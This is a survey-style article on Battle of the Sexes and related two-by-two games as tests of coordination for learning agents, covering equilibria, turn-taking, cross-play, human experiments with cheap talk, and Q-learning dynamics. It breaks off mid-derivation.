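# Battle of the Sexes and related games as tests of learning agents that must coordinate and compete

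## The game, its equilibria and why it suits the study of learning agents

Battle of the Sexes is a two-player game in which both players want to make the same choice but disagree about which choice it should be. It comes from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa introduced it in their 1957 book *Games and Decisions*. In their story, a man and a woman must each choose between a prize fight and a ballet for the evening, without talking first. The man prefers the fight and the woman the ballet, but both care more about going out together than about seeing their favourite. Later versions were gender-neutral, including one in a 1994 textbook by Martin Osborne and Ariel Rubinstein, where the pair choose between concerts. That version gave the game its other name, Bach or Stravinsky. Luzzati, Guarnieri and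 Rosa (2025) trace this history in *Expanding the educational message conveyed by the “Battle of the Sexes” game* and remark that textbooks very rarely credit Luce and Raiffa.

Many real disputes have this structure. *Battle of the Sexes* (Heller, 2026), an online tutorial, lists the contest between the VHS and Betamax video formats, the choice of a messaging platform, and governments that want to align their policies but on different terms. Learning agents, which are programs whose behaviour comes from training rather than hand-written rules, can face the same problem when they act for different people. Researchers therefore use the game and its relatives to test whether such agents can settle a conflict of interest without losing the benefits of coordinating.

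### Two equilibria and no way to choose between them

Suppose player 1 prefers Bach and player 2 prefers Stravinsky. Each picks a concert without knowing the other's pick. The table shows how much each player values each result, called their payoff, with player 1's first.

| | Player 2: Bach | Player 2: Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: Bach** | 10, 7 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1: Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 7, 10 |

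This is a conflictual coordination game, in which both players prefer several outcomes to failing to coordinate but rank those outcomes differently. Luce and Raiffa's version has the same structure but smaller payoffs (2 and 1 for meeting, −1 each for failing to meet).

The standard tool for predicting play is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing their own alone. The game has two "pure" equilibria, in which nobody randomises. In one both players choose Bach, and in the other both choose Stravinsky. If both choose Bach, player 1 would fall from 10 to 0 by switching and player 2 from 7 to 0. If both choose Stravinsky, the same holds with the numbers reversed. If they choose different concerts, either player could move from 0 to at least 7 by joining the other, so those two outcomes are not equilibria. Both pure equilibria are Pareto-optimal, meaning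 that no other outcome makes one player better off without making the other worse off.

Theory identifies two possible outcomes but doesn't determine which one the players will reach, a problem called equilibrium selection. The game is symmetric, so any reason one player has for a choice gives the other an equally good reason for the opposite choice. Player 1 may reason that Bach is the obvious choice because it offers a payoff of 10, but player 2 can say the same of Stravinsky, and if both act on this reasoning they get nothing. If both give way instead, player 1 picks Stravinsky, player 2 picks Bach, and they again fail to coordinate.

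This difficulty does not arise in two-player zero-sum games such as chess or two-player poker, where one player's gain is the other's loss. These games may have many equilibria, but all of them have the same value, and a player who follows one loses nothing if the opponent follows another. In Battle of the Sexes, players who follow different pure equilibria fail to coordinate, and both do worse than they would in either one.

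### The mixed equilibrium

The game has a third equilibrium, in which both players randomise. A player is willing to randomise only if both choices have the same expected payoff, and that condition determines the probabilities.

Let *q* be the chance that player 2 chooses Bach. Player 1 then expects 10*q* from Bach and 7(1 − *q*) from Stravinsky. These are equal when 17*q* = 7, so *q* = 7/17, about 41%. Now let *p* be the chance that player 1 chooses Bach. Player 2 expects 7*p* from Bach and 10(1 − *p*) from Stravinsky, and these are equal when *p* = 10/17, about 59%. Each player chooses their own favourite more often, but how often depends on the *other* player's payoffs, because the probabilities must keep the other player indifferent.

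The result is poor because the players meet in only 140/289 of rounds (48%). They meet at Bach with probability (10/17)(7/17) = 70/289, and at Stravinsky with the same probability. In another 100/289 of rounds (35%) each player goes to their own favourite, and in the remaining 49/289 (17%) each goes to the other's. Each player earns 70/17 on average, about 4.1, which is less than the 7 a player would get by always giving way to a partner who expected it.

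The mixed equilibrium also does poorly with other payoffs. Heller gives general formulas for a game that pays a player *a* for meeting at their favourite concert and *b* for meeting at the other. Each player picks their own favourite with probability *a*/(*a* + *b*) and earns *ab*/(*a* + *b*) on average, which is always less than *b*, the lower payoff for meeting. They meet with probability 2*ab*/(*a* + *b*)², which never exceeds one half.

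It is also hard to see why a player would stick to the equilibrium mix. Player 1 could choose Bach with probability 7/17 instead of 10/17 and average 70/17 whatever player 2 did. The equilibrium mix earns the same average if player 2 also plays its equilibrium mix, but if player 2 always chose Stravinsky, player 1 would average only 49/17, about 2.9. A cautious player 1 would therefore leave the equilibrium. But if player 2 is cautious in the same way, and so picks Bach with probability 10/17, player 1 can average about 5.9 by always choosing Bach. Player 2 can reason the same way and always choose Stravinsky, in which case both get nothing.

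### A coin, or taking turns

In the mixed equilibrium, the players randomise separately, so they can end up at different concerts. If both can see the same fair coin, they can agree to go to Bach on heads and Stravinsky on tails. They then meet every time, and each earns ½ × 10 + ½ × 7 = 8.5 on average. Nobody has to enforce the agreement, because once the coin lands, each player expects the other to follow it and would get 0 instead of 10 or 7 by going to the other concert.

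Robert Aumann formalised this idea in 1974 as correlated equilibrium, in which players tie their choices to signals they receive and none gains by deviating alone. He explained it with a game of exactly this form, though Luzzati and colleagues point out that Luce and Raiffa had already described the couple tossing a coin. Weighting the coin towards heads moves the average payoffs from 8.5 each towards 10 for player 1 and 7 for player 2, and every weighting in between gives an equilibrium.

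Two people who can talk do not need the coin. Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin suggested in 1996 that both players say "odd" or "even" at the same moment. Matching answers would send them to one concert and different answers to the other. If at least one of them picks at random, the result is as fair as a coin toss. However, Luzzati and colleagues think it very likely that the players would spend the conversation arguing for their own favourites instead.

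When the game repeats, the players can also share by alternating, meeting at Bach in one round and at Stravinsky in the next. Over any even number of rounds, this too gives each of them an average of 8.5 per round. Alternating requires only a common record of whose turn it is, without a coin or conversation, so experimenters look for it in people as well as in programs.

Alternation is an equilibrium even when both players know which round is the last. Suppose the rule in a ten-round game is to choose Bach in odd-numbered rounds and Stravinsky in even-numbered ones, whatever has happened so far. Player 2 follows this rule, and player 1 considers breaking it in some round.

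1. Player 2's later choices depend only on the number of the round, so nothing player 1 does now can change them.
2. The only effect of breaking the rule is therefore on the present round.
3. In an odd round player 2 is at Bach, and player 1 would get 0 instead of 10. In an even round player 2 is at Stravinsky, and player 1 would get 0 instead of 7.

Player 1 loses by breaking the rule in any round, including the tenth, and the same reasoning applies to player 2. The proof works because the choices in every round are already an equilibrium of the stage game, the single round that the players repeat. The pattern therefore doesn't depend on threats of punishment, which could lose their force as the last round approaches.

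By the same argument, any fixed schedule of meetings is an equilibrium, including ten evenings of Bach, which give player 1 100 points and player 2 only 70. Ten rounds allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 such schedules, of which 252 split the favourites evenly and give each player 85. Repetition therefore makes a fair result possible but also enlarges the selection problem. Alternation is simple and never puts either player more than 3 points ahead. *The Coordination Gap* (2026), a paper on how to measure turn-taking, identifies it in a related game as the pattern that combines full efficiency with equal access. Two agents still have to find it and agree on who goes first.

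### Three neighbouring games

The distinctive features of Battle of the Sexes are easiest to see by comparing it with three other two-by-two games. The payoffs below are illustrative and use the same scale as the concert example.

In pure coordination the players have no quarrel. Either concert suits both equally well.

| Pure coordination | Player 2: Bach | Player 2: Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: Bach** | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
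| **Player 1: Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 10, 10 |

They may still miss each other, but only because neither knows which concert the other will choose. One message naming a concert solves this, since neither has any reason to object. In Battle of the Sexes, sending that message is also an attempt to get the larger payoff.

The Prisoner's Dilemma has the opposite character. Each player can cooperate or defect, and defecting pays more whatever the other does.

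| Prisoner's Dilemma | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 7, 7 | 0, 10 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 10, 0 | 3, 3 |

In this Prisoner's Dilemma, the cooperative outcome is obvious, since both players cooperate and both get 7, but each is tempted to defect. If the players know which round is the last, standard reasoning predicts defection in that round because no later round remains in which to respond to it, then in the round before, and so on back to the first. Battle of the Sexes has no such temptation, since a player gains nothing by failing to meet a partner, but the players have no agreed idea of which outcome is the cooperative one. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) argue in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* that research on learning agents has relied heavily on games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a single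 cooperative outcome stands out. Success in those games may reveal little about games with several such outcomes.

Chicken is the game most closely related to Battle of the Sexes. The survey *Evolutionary games on graphs* takes its description from Bertrand Russell: two drivers speed towards each other down the middle of a road, and the first to swerve loses face. A driver yields by swerving and insists by driving on.

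| Chicken | Player 2 yields | Player 2 insists |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 yields** | 7, 7 | 3, 10 |
| **Player 1 insists** | 10, 3 | 0, 0 |

Chicken is usually contrasted with Battle of the Sexes because its players want to do different things, while those in Battle of the Sexes want to do the same thing. This difference depends partly on how the actions are labelled. If choosing one's own favourite concert is called "insisting" and choosing the other player's is called "yielding", the players in Battle of the Sexes also want to do different things.

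| Battle of the Sexes | Player 2 yields | Player 2 insists |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 yields** | 0, 0 | 7, 10 |
| **Player 1 insists** | 10, 7 | 0, 0 |

Both games reward one player for insisting and the other for yielding. They differ in the top left cell, where both players yield. Yielding is safe in Chicken, because two drivers who both swerve are fine and a driver who swerves is sure of at least 3. It isn't safe in Battle of the Sexes, where two players who both yield do as badly as two who both insist. An agent built to give way whenever there is a conflict would therefore fail completely with a copy of itself in Battle of the Sexes.

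Small changes to the payoffs turn one of these games into another. *Evolutionary Markovian Strategies in 2 x 2 Spatial Games* explains that Chicken becomes a game called Leader if the payoff for mutual yielding drops below the payoff for yielding to someone who insists (here, from 7 to under 3). Leader becomes Hero if the player who yields then gets a higher payoff than the one who insists. The concert game has Leader's order of payoffs, except that its two kinds of failure have equal payoffs. In biology, however, "Battle of the Sexes" means a different game, according to *Evolutionary games on graphs*. That game resembles Matching Pennies, in which one player wins by matching and the other by differing.

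### What the game can test

The most basic measurement is whether two agents reach a matched outcome, and which one. *VS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for models that process images as well as text, recommends a version of the game for studying equilibrium selection, bargaining and fairness. A red player and a blue player move around a five-by-five grid that holds a red block and a blue block. If both go to the red block, the red player earns 2 points and the blue player earns 1. If both go to the blue block, the scores are reversed. If they go to different blocks, neither earns any points.

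The game also shows how an agent handles stubbornness, both its own and other players'. Luce and Raiffa observed that a player gains by announcing a choice first, provided the other player believes it. If the man says he is going to the fight and the woman believes him, her best reply is to go too. In a zero-sum game, revealing a choice early never helps. Luce and Raiffa added that a high-handed announcement may cause resentment, which would change the payoffs.

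*Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026) simulates several types of agent, including one that stuck to its own favourite option. When two of these agents played each other, they never coordinated and scored zero. Against each kind of agent that learned from its results, the stubborn agent got its preferred outcome because the learner adapted. A high score in this game can therefore mean that an agent coordinates well or that its partners give in, and one player's score alone is not enough to tell which.

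Repeated play introduces the question of fairness over time. Over ten rounds, always meeting at Bach gives the players 100 and 70, while alternating gives them 85 each. Both patterns total 170, so a researcher who looks only at the joint payoff would rate them equal.

Finally, researchers can use the game to test how agents fare with unfamiliar partners. In self-play, an agent meets the partner it trained with, or a copy of itself. In cross-play, it meets a partner that trained separately, or a different model. ("Self-play" also refers to the training method in which an agent practises against itself.) Each agent has a policy, a rule for choosing an action from what it has observed. Suppose two pairs have each trained together, and pair A always meets at Bach while pair B always meets at Stravinsky.

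- Self-play: pair A earns 10 and 7, and pair B earns 7 and 10.
- Cross-play: A's player 1 goes to Bach and B's player 2 to Stravinsky, for 0 and 0; B's player 1 goes to Stravinsky and A's player 2 to Bach, for 0 and 0.

Both pairs look perfect until someone exchanges their members. The first mixed pair fails because both insist and the second because both yield, although no agent has changed its behaviour. Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025), in *Expected Return Symmetries*, define the cross-play score of two training runs as the average over these two mixed teams:

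XP(A, B) = ½ [ J(A₁, B₂) + J(B₁, A₂) ],

where J is the total reward that a team collects and the small numbers mark which player comes from which run. They illustrate it with two chess players who greet each other by handshake or fist bump and score 1 if the gestures match and −1 if they do not. A pair that always shakes hands scores 1 with itself, as does a pair that always bumps fists, and the cross-play score between them is −1. That formula assumes a reward which the whole team shares. In Battle of the Sexes each player has their own, so a researcher has to decide how to combine them, for instance by a welfare function, a rule that scores outcomes for the players jointly.

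This can happen even when training works as intended. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) describes robots that learn by self-play to swerve out of each other's way. Each training run settles at random on left or right, so robots from different runs crash half the time. Similarly, if each run of the concert game is equally likely to settle on Bach or Stravinsky, two agents from different runs meet half the time and earn 4.25 each on average. That is barely more than the 4.1 of the mixed equilibrium, even though each agent always meets the partner it trained with.

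*“Other-Play” for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term zero-shot coordination for working with a new partner without any joint practice. In its main example, two strangers each pull one of ten levers and earn 1 point if they pull the same one. If nothing distinguishes the levers, they succeed one time in ten. If one lever is worth only 0.9 points, they can match every time by choosing it, because it is the only one that differs from the rest. Agents trained by ordinary self-play earned the full 1.0 with their own partners but failed entirely with agents from other training runs. The paper's alternative, other-play, shows each agent a randomly relabelled version of the game during training, so that arbitrary conventions no longer work. Those agents chose the 0.9 lever and kept their score with new partners. The lever game involves no conflict of interest,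 however. In Battle of the Sexes, a stranger must guess a partner's convention when the two prefer different ones, and neither concert stands out as the 0.9 lever does.

### Limits of a two-by-two game

Many real conflicts have a middle option, which this game lacks only because it offers two choices. Luzzati and colleagues add one, and make each person's payoff the sum of the value of the event and the value of company. Suppose company is worth 5, one's favourite event 4, the disliked event 0, and a film 2 to both. Meeting at the fight then gives payoffs of 9 and 5, meeting at the ballet 5 and 9, and meeting at the film 7 each. Meeting at the film is an equilibrium with the same total payoff as the other two meetings, and it splits that total evenly in a single evening, without a coin toss or turn-taking. An agent that fails the two-choice game might do well in this one because a compromise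 is available.

The same breakdown shows a mismatch in the original story. Luce and Raiffa wrote that the man much prefers the fight, yet in their payoffs a man on his own is equally unhappy at either event. If going alone to one's favourite is worth 4, as it is with these numbers, the two pure equilibria remain. If the value of company falls from 5 to 3, though, each person does best by going to their favourite whatever the other does, so they spend the evening apart. If only one of them values company that little, that person goes to their favourite regardless and the other follows. Whether a real dispute is a Battle of the Sexes therefore depends on how much each side would lose by walking away, but the standard game assumes that every failure to coordinate is equally bad.

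The game also artificially prevents the players from talking. Farrell and Rabin objected that the simple version "assumes the couple is rather odd", since normal couples would discuss where to go. In their view the interaction is a negotiation, and forbidding talk removes most of it. A single simultaneous choice also leaves out movement. *The Coordination Gap* studies one version in which agents travel towards their destinations and can watch each other's approach before committing. This gives a stubborn agent time to show its intentions and a flexible one time to change course. Results from the matrix game need not carry over to such settings.

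The running example is also unusually symmetric, since swapping both the players and the concerts leaves the game unchanged. Tossing a fair coin to choose the concert is therefore the natural solution, and Stastny and colleagues observe that any impartial standard of fairness would select it. When the payoffs are asymmetric, reasonable standards of fairness can select different outcomes.

Last, both players know every payoff in the table. Stastny and colleagues list this as a limitation of their experiments, because the people who deploy agents may not share a model of the situation, and negotiating parties often have reasons not to disclose their preferences honestly. Even the plain concert game changes if neither player knows which composer the other prefers, since it then has equilibria in which the two sometimes end up at different concerts.

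## How people play it, with and without messages

People who play Battle of the Sexes repeatedly with the same partner often take turns, but many pairs do not. In *Learning to Alternate*, Arifovic and Ledyard (2018) had pairs of participants at the California Institute of Technology play 40 rounds. When a pair met, the player whose favourite place it was earned 15 points and the other earned 9. If they failed to meet, both earned 0. Alternating throughout would give each player 480 points ($4.80), while always meeting in the same place would give one player 600 ($6.00) and the other 360 ($3.60).

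Players entered a number from 0 to 1, where 0 meant insisting on one's own favourite and 1 meant yielding. A number in between paid what a player would earn on average by yielding with that probability. The researchers also ran a version with asymmetric payoffs, in which player 1 earned 20 or 9 for meeting, player 2 earned 17 or 10, and each earned 3 if they failed to meet. In half the conditions players knew both sets of payoffs, and in the other half they knew only their own. Arifovic and Ledyard then sorted the pairs by their play in the last four rounds.

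| Players knew | Payoffs | Pairs | Alternated | Settled on one outcome | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both players' payoffs | Symmetric | 20 | 8 (40%) | 6 (30%) | 6 (30%) |
| Both players' payoffs | Asymmetric | 20 | 8 (40%) | 11 (55%) | 1 (5%) |
| Only their own | Symmetric | 21 | 6 (29%) | 11 (52%) | 4 (19%) |
| Only their own | Asymmetric | 20 | 1 (5%) | 13 (65%) | 6 (30%) |

Each condition had about 20 pairs, so one pair changes a percentage by about five points. The difference between 8 of 20 pairs and 6 of 21 therefore means little, though a drop to a single pair is harder to explain by chance. The table also understates sharing in a broader sense, because a pair that switched places every five rounds could look settled in the last four. Something like this happened in 16% of pairs.

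Pairs that found a pattern usually found it early. When payoffs were symmetric and both players knew them, pairs that settled on one outcome did so from about round 6 on average, and pairs that alternated did so from about round 8. A ten-round game would end soon after the average alternating pair began alternating.

These figures are not a fixed standard for human play. Arifovic and Ledyard deliberately recruited people with little experience of turn-taking games, which may have reduced alternation. *Normative conflict and history dependence in repeated coordination games* (Romero and Zhang, 2018) cites another experiment in which players took turns in more than 80% of repeated games.

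Even dividing the game into rounds affects play, because each new round gives players a cue to switch. Zhao (2021), in *Taking Turns in Continuous Time*, compared ordinary rounds with a version in which players could respond at any moment and had no natural cue to switch. Adding a signal that did not affect payoffs greatly improved both coordination and alternation.

### A model of learning to alternate

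Alternation is an equilibrium of the repeated game, but that does not explain how two people arrive at it. Arifovic and Ledyard point out that standard models of learning from rewards settle on one of the two meeting places and never alternate. Their own model, Individual Evolutionary Learning, lets an agent consider sequences of choices instead of one choice at a time.

1. **A pool of plans.** The agent starts with 180 random plans. Each is a short list of choices, such as "insist, then yield", that does not depend on what the partner does. Every round the agent moves each plan forward by one step, to keep it in time with play.
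2. **Experimentation.** When the agent is due to choose a new plan, it first makes some random changes. It adjusts the numbers in each plan with probability 3.3%, and adds or removes a step with probability 0.33%.
3. **Scoring.** The agent works out what each plan would have earned on average over the last few rounds, given what the partner actually did.
4. **Replication.** To fill each of the 180 places in the new pool, it draws two plans at random from the old one and copies whichever scored higher. Copies of successful plans build up.
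5. **Random choice.** The agent picks a plan with a probability proportional to its score, follows it to the end, and then returns to step 2.

Alternation is hard to discover this way because turn-taking plans multiply only when the partner is already taking turns, and two agents with random plans seldom start out doing so. Suppose plans have at most two steps, the payoffs are 15 and 9, and the partner has just insisted and then yielded. The plan "yield, then insist" would have earned an average of 12, always insisting 7.5, and always yielding 4.5. If the partner had yielded both times, always insisting would have earned 15 and the alternating plan only 7.5. If the partner had insisted both times, always yielding would have earned 9 and the alternating plan 4.5.

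Arifovic and Ledyard simulated 2,500 pairs of these agents in the symmetric game. With one-step plans, 96% settled on a single outcome. With plans of up to two steps, 70% settled, 5% alternated and 25% did neither. With plans of up to four steps, only 1% alternated and 62% did neither.

That is far below the 40% of human pairs who alternated when they knew both players' payoffs. But the agents had less information than those people, because the model uses only the agent's own payoffs and the partner's past choices. People with the same limited information behaved almost exactly like the two-step agents in the asymmetric game. Of the human pairs, 65% settled, 5% alternated and 30% did neither, compared with 64%, 6% and 30% in the simulation. Arifovic and Ledyard call this close match "particularly lucky" and would not expect another 20 pairs to repeat it exactly.

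In a typical human pair that alternated early, one player took turns from the first round and the other soon joined in, so the first player had evidently come to the game with the idea. To account for such better-informed players, the researchers gave some agents, which they called "inspired", a starting pool containing only copies of "insist, then yield". These agents could still lose this strategy if it scored badly.

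In the symmetric game, 91% of pairs ended up alternating when an inspired agent met an ordinary one, but only 61% did when both agents were inspired. Two inspired agents both try to take turns, but each insists in the first round and yields in the second, so they keep failing to coordinate until random changes put them out of step with each other.

The researchers then looked for the share of inspired agents that best matched how each group of people played. For players who knew only their own payoffs, shares of 15% in the symmetric game and zero in the asymmetric game reproduced every percentage to within two percentage points. The match was less close for players who knew both sets of payoffs.

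| Players knew both payoffs | Best share of inspired agents | | Alternated | Settled | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | 25% | Model | 41% | 40% | 19% |
| | | People | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Asymmetric | 18% | Model | 32% | 44% | 24% |
| | | People | 40% | 55% | 5% |

These gaps do not refute the model, because results vary a good deal between sessions of only 20 pairs. In simulated sessions of that size, a gap at least as large as the one in the asymmetric game would occur about 11% of the time. But the researchers chose the share of inspired agents separately for each condition after seeing the results, so a good fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. They also don't explain where the inspiration comes from, though it could be earlier experience of taking turns or an analysis of the game.

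Arifovic and Ledyard suspect that the model leaves out fairness and stubbornness. In a symmetric game, players who want equal payoffs may refuse to accept the lower payoff, which would leave more pairs without a pattern. When payoffs are asymmetric, a fair result is less obvious, and a player may give in sooner. Both guesses fit the direction of the errors, but nobody tested them in this experiment.

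### When equal turns give unequal payoffs

In the asymmetric game above, taking equal turns gave the players nearly equal payoffs, averaging 14.5 and 13.5. Romero and Zhang used a game in which equal turns could lead to very unequal payoffs. Meeting at player 2's favourite gave 10 points to player 2 and nothing to player 1. Meeting at player 1's favourite gave between 10 and 50 points to player 1, depending on the match, and nothing to player 2. If they failed to meet, both lost a point.

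Suppose player 1's favourite is worth 20. Three rules for sharing then look reasonable, and they recommend different things.

| Rule | Pattern | Player 1's average | Player 2's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | Always player 1's favourite | 20 | 0 |
| Equal turns | Each favourite in alternate rounds | 10 | 5 |
| Equal payoffs | Player 1's favourite once, then player 2's twice | 6.7 | 6.7 |

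The experiment had 144 participants. Each played five partners in succession, for between 67 and 142 rounds per partner. For half of the participants, player 1's favourite was worth 10 points with the first partner and rose by 10 with each new one, to 50. The other half played the same five games in reverse order.

In the matches with unequal payoffs, 23% of pairs ended up taking equal turns, 18% equalised their payoffs, and only 5% maximised the total payoff. Another 5% always met at player 2's favourite, which gives the lowest total of any fixed meeting place, and 49% reached none of these patterns. The inequality seems to have caused much of the difficulty in coordinating. In the first match, before anyone had experience, pairs with equal payoffs were roughly twice as likely to adopt one of the sharing rules as pairs with the 50-point favourite.

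One pair at the 20-point level lost points by disagreeing about what was fair. One player kept alternating, while the other held out for equal payoffs and later described the aim as "Try to make everyone earn equal money". Both ended up with about 4.5 points a round. They would each have earned more under either rule, since the equal-payoff pattern gives both players 6.7 and alternation gives one player 10 and the other 5. Romero and Zhang also saw signs of self-interest in the choice of rule, as players with the valuable favourite tended to propose equal turns and their partners tended to prefer equal payoffs.

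The order of the games affected which rule people chose. The third match gives the fairest comparison, because people in both groups had already played with two partners and player 1's favourite was worth 30 points in each group.

| Third match | Equal turns | Equal payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality had been rising | 33% | 14% |
| Inequality had been falling | 19% | 25% |

People who began with equal payoffs could share by simple alternation, and many kept alternating when it no longer equalised payoffs. Those who began with a large inequality were more inclined to equalise payoffs. With 12 groups of six people in each condition, neither difference in the table is statistically significant at the 5% level. An analysis of all the unequal matches shows the same pattern more strongly, with pairs in the falling group having about 4.5 times the other group's odds of choosing equal payoffs over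 equal turns.

Experience with particular partners had an even larger association with later play. A new pair was 19 percentage points more likely to reach the equal-payoff pattern if one member had already reached it with someone else, and 86 points more likely if both had. For equal turns, the increases were 15 and 48 points. Part of this association may reflect the players themselves, since someone willing to equalise payoffs with one partner is probably willing to do so with the next. Romero and Zhang doubt that this is the whole explanation, because both kinds of turn-taking became more common over time in the falling group.

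The players carried over a principle as well as a habit. They had to change their pattern to keep payoffs equal, because that requires giving player 1 their favourite outcome in one round in six when it is worth 50, but one in five when it is worth 40. An agent with no record of its partner's past play would lack information that evidently matters when people play.

### Why one speaker helps more than two

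In a single round, players have no earlier behaviour to go on, but they can send each other messages. Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1989), in *Communication in the Battle of the Sexes Game*, let players state which action they planned to take. The messages were "cheap talk", meaning they cost nothing and did not commit the sender. The researchers compared four arrangements. The percentages below come from Agranov's review, *Communication in Games*, except for the three-round condition, which is taken from Crawford's (1998) review, *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk*.

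| Messages before play | Pairs that coordinated |
|---|---|
| None | 48% |
| Both players, one round | 55% |
| Both players, three rounds | 63% |
| One player only | 95% |

Crawford, who draws on three papers by the same team, puts the rate without messages at 41%. On either figure, people who could not talk did no better than if each had tossed a coin. Messages helped only modestly when both players could send them, but almost solved the problem when only one could.

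Luce and Raiffa pointed out that a player who believes a partner's announcement does best to go along with it. The listener in this game also has good reason to believe it because, as the economist Charness observes, the speaker has no reason to deceive and wants to convey the message only if it is true.

When both players speak at once, each can announce their own favourite, and the messages then give neither player a reason to yield. Crawford calls this the problem of breaking symmetry. Something has to distinguish the players before one can lead and the other follow. Choosing only one of them to speak distinguishes them before any message is sent.

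Joseph Farrell analysed how far two-way messages can help, and his argument applies easily to the payoffs of 10 and 7. He assumed that the players treat their first matching announcements as an agreement and ignore all others. If their announcements never match, they play the mixed equilibrium, which gives each of them about 4.1. Because their positions are identical, both choose their announcements with the same probabilities.

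With one round of messages, each player names their own favourite with probability 100/149, or 67%, and their announcements match 44% of the time. When the announcements differ, the players still coordinate by chance 48% of the time, so they coordinate in 71% of games overall. This rises to 80% with two rounds of messages and 82% with three.

However many rounds of messages the players add, their coordination rate never exceeds 14/17 (about 82.4%), at which each player expects 7 points. It can't go higher because a player who concedes gets 7, so if holding out earned more than 7 on average, both would hold out and they would never agree. If only one player can send a message, the rate can reach 100%, and the average payoff is 8.5 if each player is equally likely to be chosen as the speaker. These percentages depend on the size of the payoffs, but Crawford judges the experimental results very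 close to predictions based on Farrell's analysis.

The advantage of a single speaker does not extend to every coordination game. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters do best if both go after a stag, but either can safely catch a hare alone. They agree on the best outcome and need only reassurance that the other will join the hunt. Crawford reports that 90% of pairs went for the stag with two-way messages, 53% with one-way messages, and almost none without messages. One-way messages made little difference in Chicken, where Agranov reports coordination rates of 53% with a message and 48% without. Players in Chicken may be tempted to try for mutual yielding, which gives both a good payoff but is not an equilibrium.

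The one-way result is also weak evidence about fairness. Pairs almost always met at the speaker's favourite, but Cooper and colleagues picked the speaker at random, so each player had an equal chance of being favoured. If the same player were the speaker every time, the pair could coordinate perfectly while the other player always got the smaller payoff.

Players in these experiments knew each other's payoffs. When players do not know them, messages can also reveal how much each player cares about the outcome. Agranov describes an experiment in which people exaggerated how much they cared, but free-form conversation still raised coordination to 85%. *Communicating in a Coordination Game with Private Information* (Cabrales, Drouvelis and colleagues, 2025) found that participants told the truth about 80% of the time, and that payoffs were again higher when only one player sent messages.

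Messages can also help people coordinate with a program. *Cooperating with Machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2017) describes S#, an algorithm that chooses among ready-made strategies. It looks for strategies that could earn its target payoff and that fit its partner's latest proposal, and it announces its plans in phrases from a fixed list, which its human partners also used. In a game where two players had to learn to share a set of blocks by taking turns, S# earned substantially more with human partners when they could exchange messages. In another study, 66 people played games that included Chicken and the Alternator Game. Messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both between two people and between a person and S#, although that average also includes a Prisoner's Dilemma. Letting both players send messages had helped only a little in 1989, but in a repeated game a single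 proposal can give each player a turn.

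## Simple learners in the matrix game

A program can learn to play Battle of the Sexes without messages, a plan for taking turns or even the payoff table. It tries both concerts, tracks the payoff from each and gradually favours the better one. Two such learners usually end up at the same concert. Which concert they settle on depends on where they start and how fast each learns, and the slower learner often gets its favourite.

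### Learning from one's own payoffs

The standard algorithm of this kind is Q-learning. The agent keeps an estimate, called a Q-value, of what each action is worth. After choosing action *i* and receiving a reward *r*, it updates the estimate for that action:

Q(*i*) ← Q(*i*) + α[*r* − Q(*i*)]

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far each new result moves the estimate. Suppose player 1 values Bach at 5 and α is 0.1. If both players choose Bach, player 1 receives 10 and the estimate rises to 5.5. If player 1 chooses Bach again but player 2 chooses Stravinsky, player 1 receives nothing and the estimate falls to 4.95. The full algorithm also adds the discounted value of the rewards the agent expects later, which matters most when its actions change the situation it will face.

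An agent must sometimes try the action that looks worse, or it might never discover that its estimates are wrong. Under ε-greedy exploration, it picks at random with a small probability ε and otherwise picks the action with the higher estimate. Under Boltzmann exploration, it picks each action with a probability proportional to e^(Q/*T*), where Q is the action's estimate and *T* is the temperature. If two estimates differ by *T*, the action with the higher estimate is about 2.7 times as likely to be picked as the other.

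In independent Q-learning, each agent runs this algorithm separately and treats its partner as part of the environment. This works well if the partner's behaviour is fixed. If player 2 chooses Bach 60% of the time, Bach is worth 6 to player 1 on average and Stravinsky 2.8, and player 1's estimates will approach those values. But player 2 is learning too. If its chance of choosing Bach falls to 20%, Bach is worth 2 and Stravinsky 5.6, so player 1's estimates are out of date and its best choice is now Stravinsky. When player 1 adjusts, the values of player 2's choices also change.

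Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss (2025), in *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning*, note that the usual convergence guarantees assume a fixed environment and so do not apply when several agents are learning at once. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, similarly explains that an independent learner faces an ordinary single-agent problem if the other agents do not change their policies, but not if they are all learning too.

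### Two destinations and a dividing line

Replicator dynamics are a simplified model of this process, with the luck averaged out. They come from evolutionary biology, where they describe how a type of behaviour spreads when it does better than average. *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games* (Kianercy and Galstyan, 2011) derives them from Q-learning by making the updates very small and frequent, using the average reward for each action, and rewriting the changes in Q-values as changes in action probabilities. The paper's version has an extra term for exploration, which the next few paragraphs leave out.

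Let *x* and *y* be the probabilities that players 1 and 2 choose Bach. In the running example, they change at the rates

*x*′ = *a*·*x*(1 − *x*)(17*y* − 7)

*y*′ = *b*·*y*(1 − *y*)(17*x* − 10)

where *a* and *b* are the two learning speeds. The term 17*y* − 7 is player 1's expected payoff from Bach, 10*y*, minus its expected payoff from Stravinsky, 7(1 − *y*). Player 1 therefore moves towards Bach when *y* is above 7/17, and player 2 does so when *x* is above 10/17. The factors *x*(1 − *x*) and *y*(1 − *y*) slow a player down when it is already nearly certain of its choice.

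Both rates are zero at the mixed equilibrium, where *x* = 10/17 and *y* = 7/17, so a pair that starts exactly there stays there. To see what happens nearby, move *x* by a small amount *u* and *y* by a small amount *v*. To a close approximation,

*u*′ = (70/17)*a*·*v* and *v*′ = (70/17)*b*·*u*.

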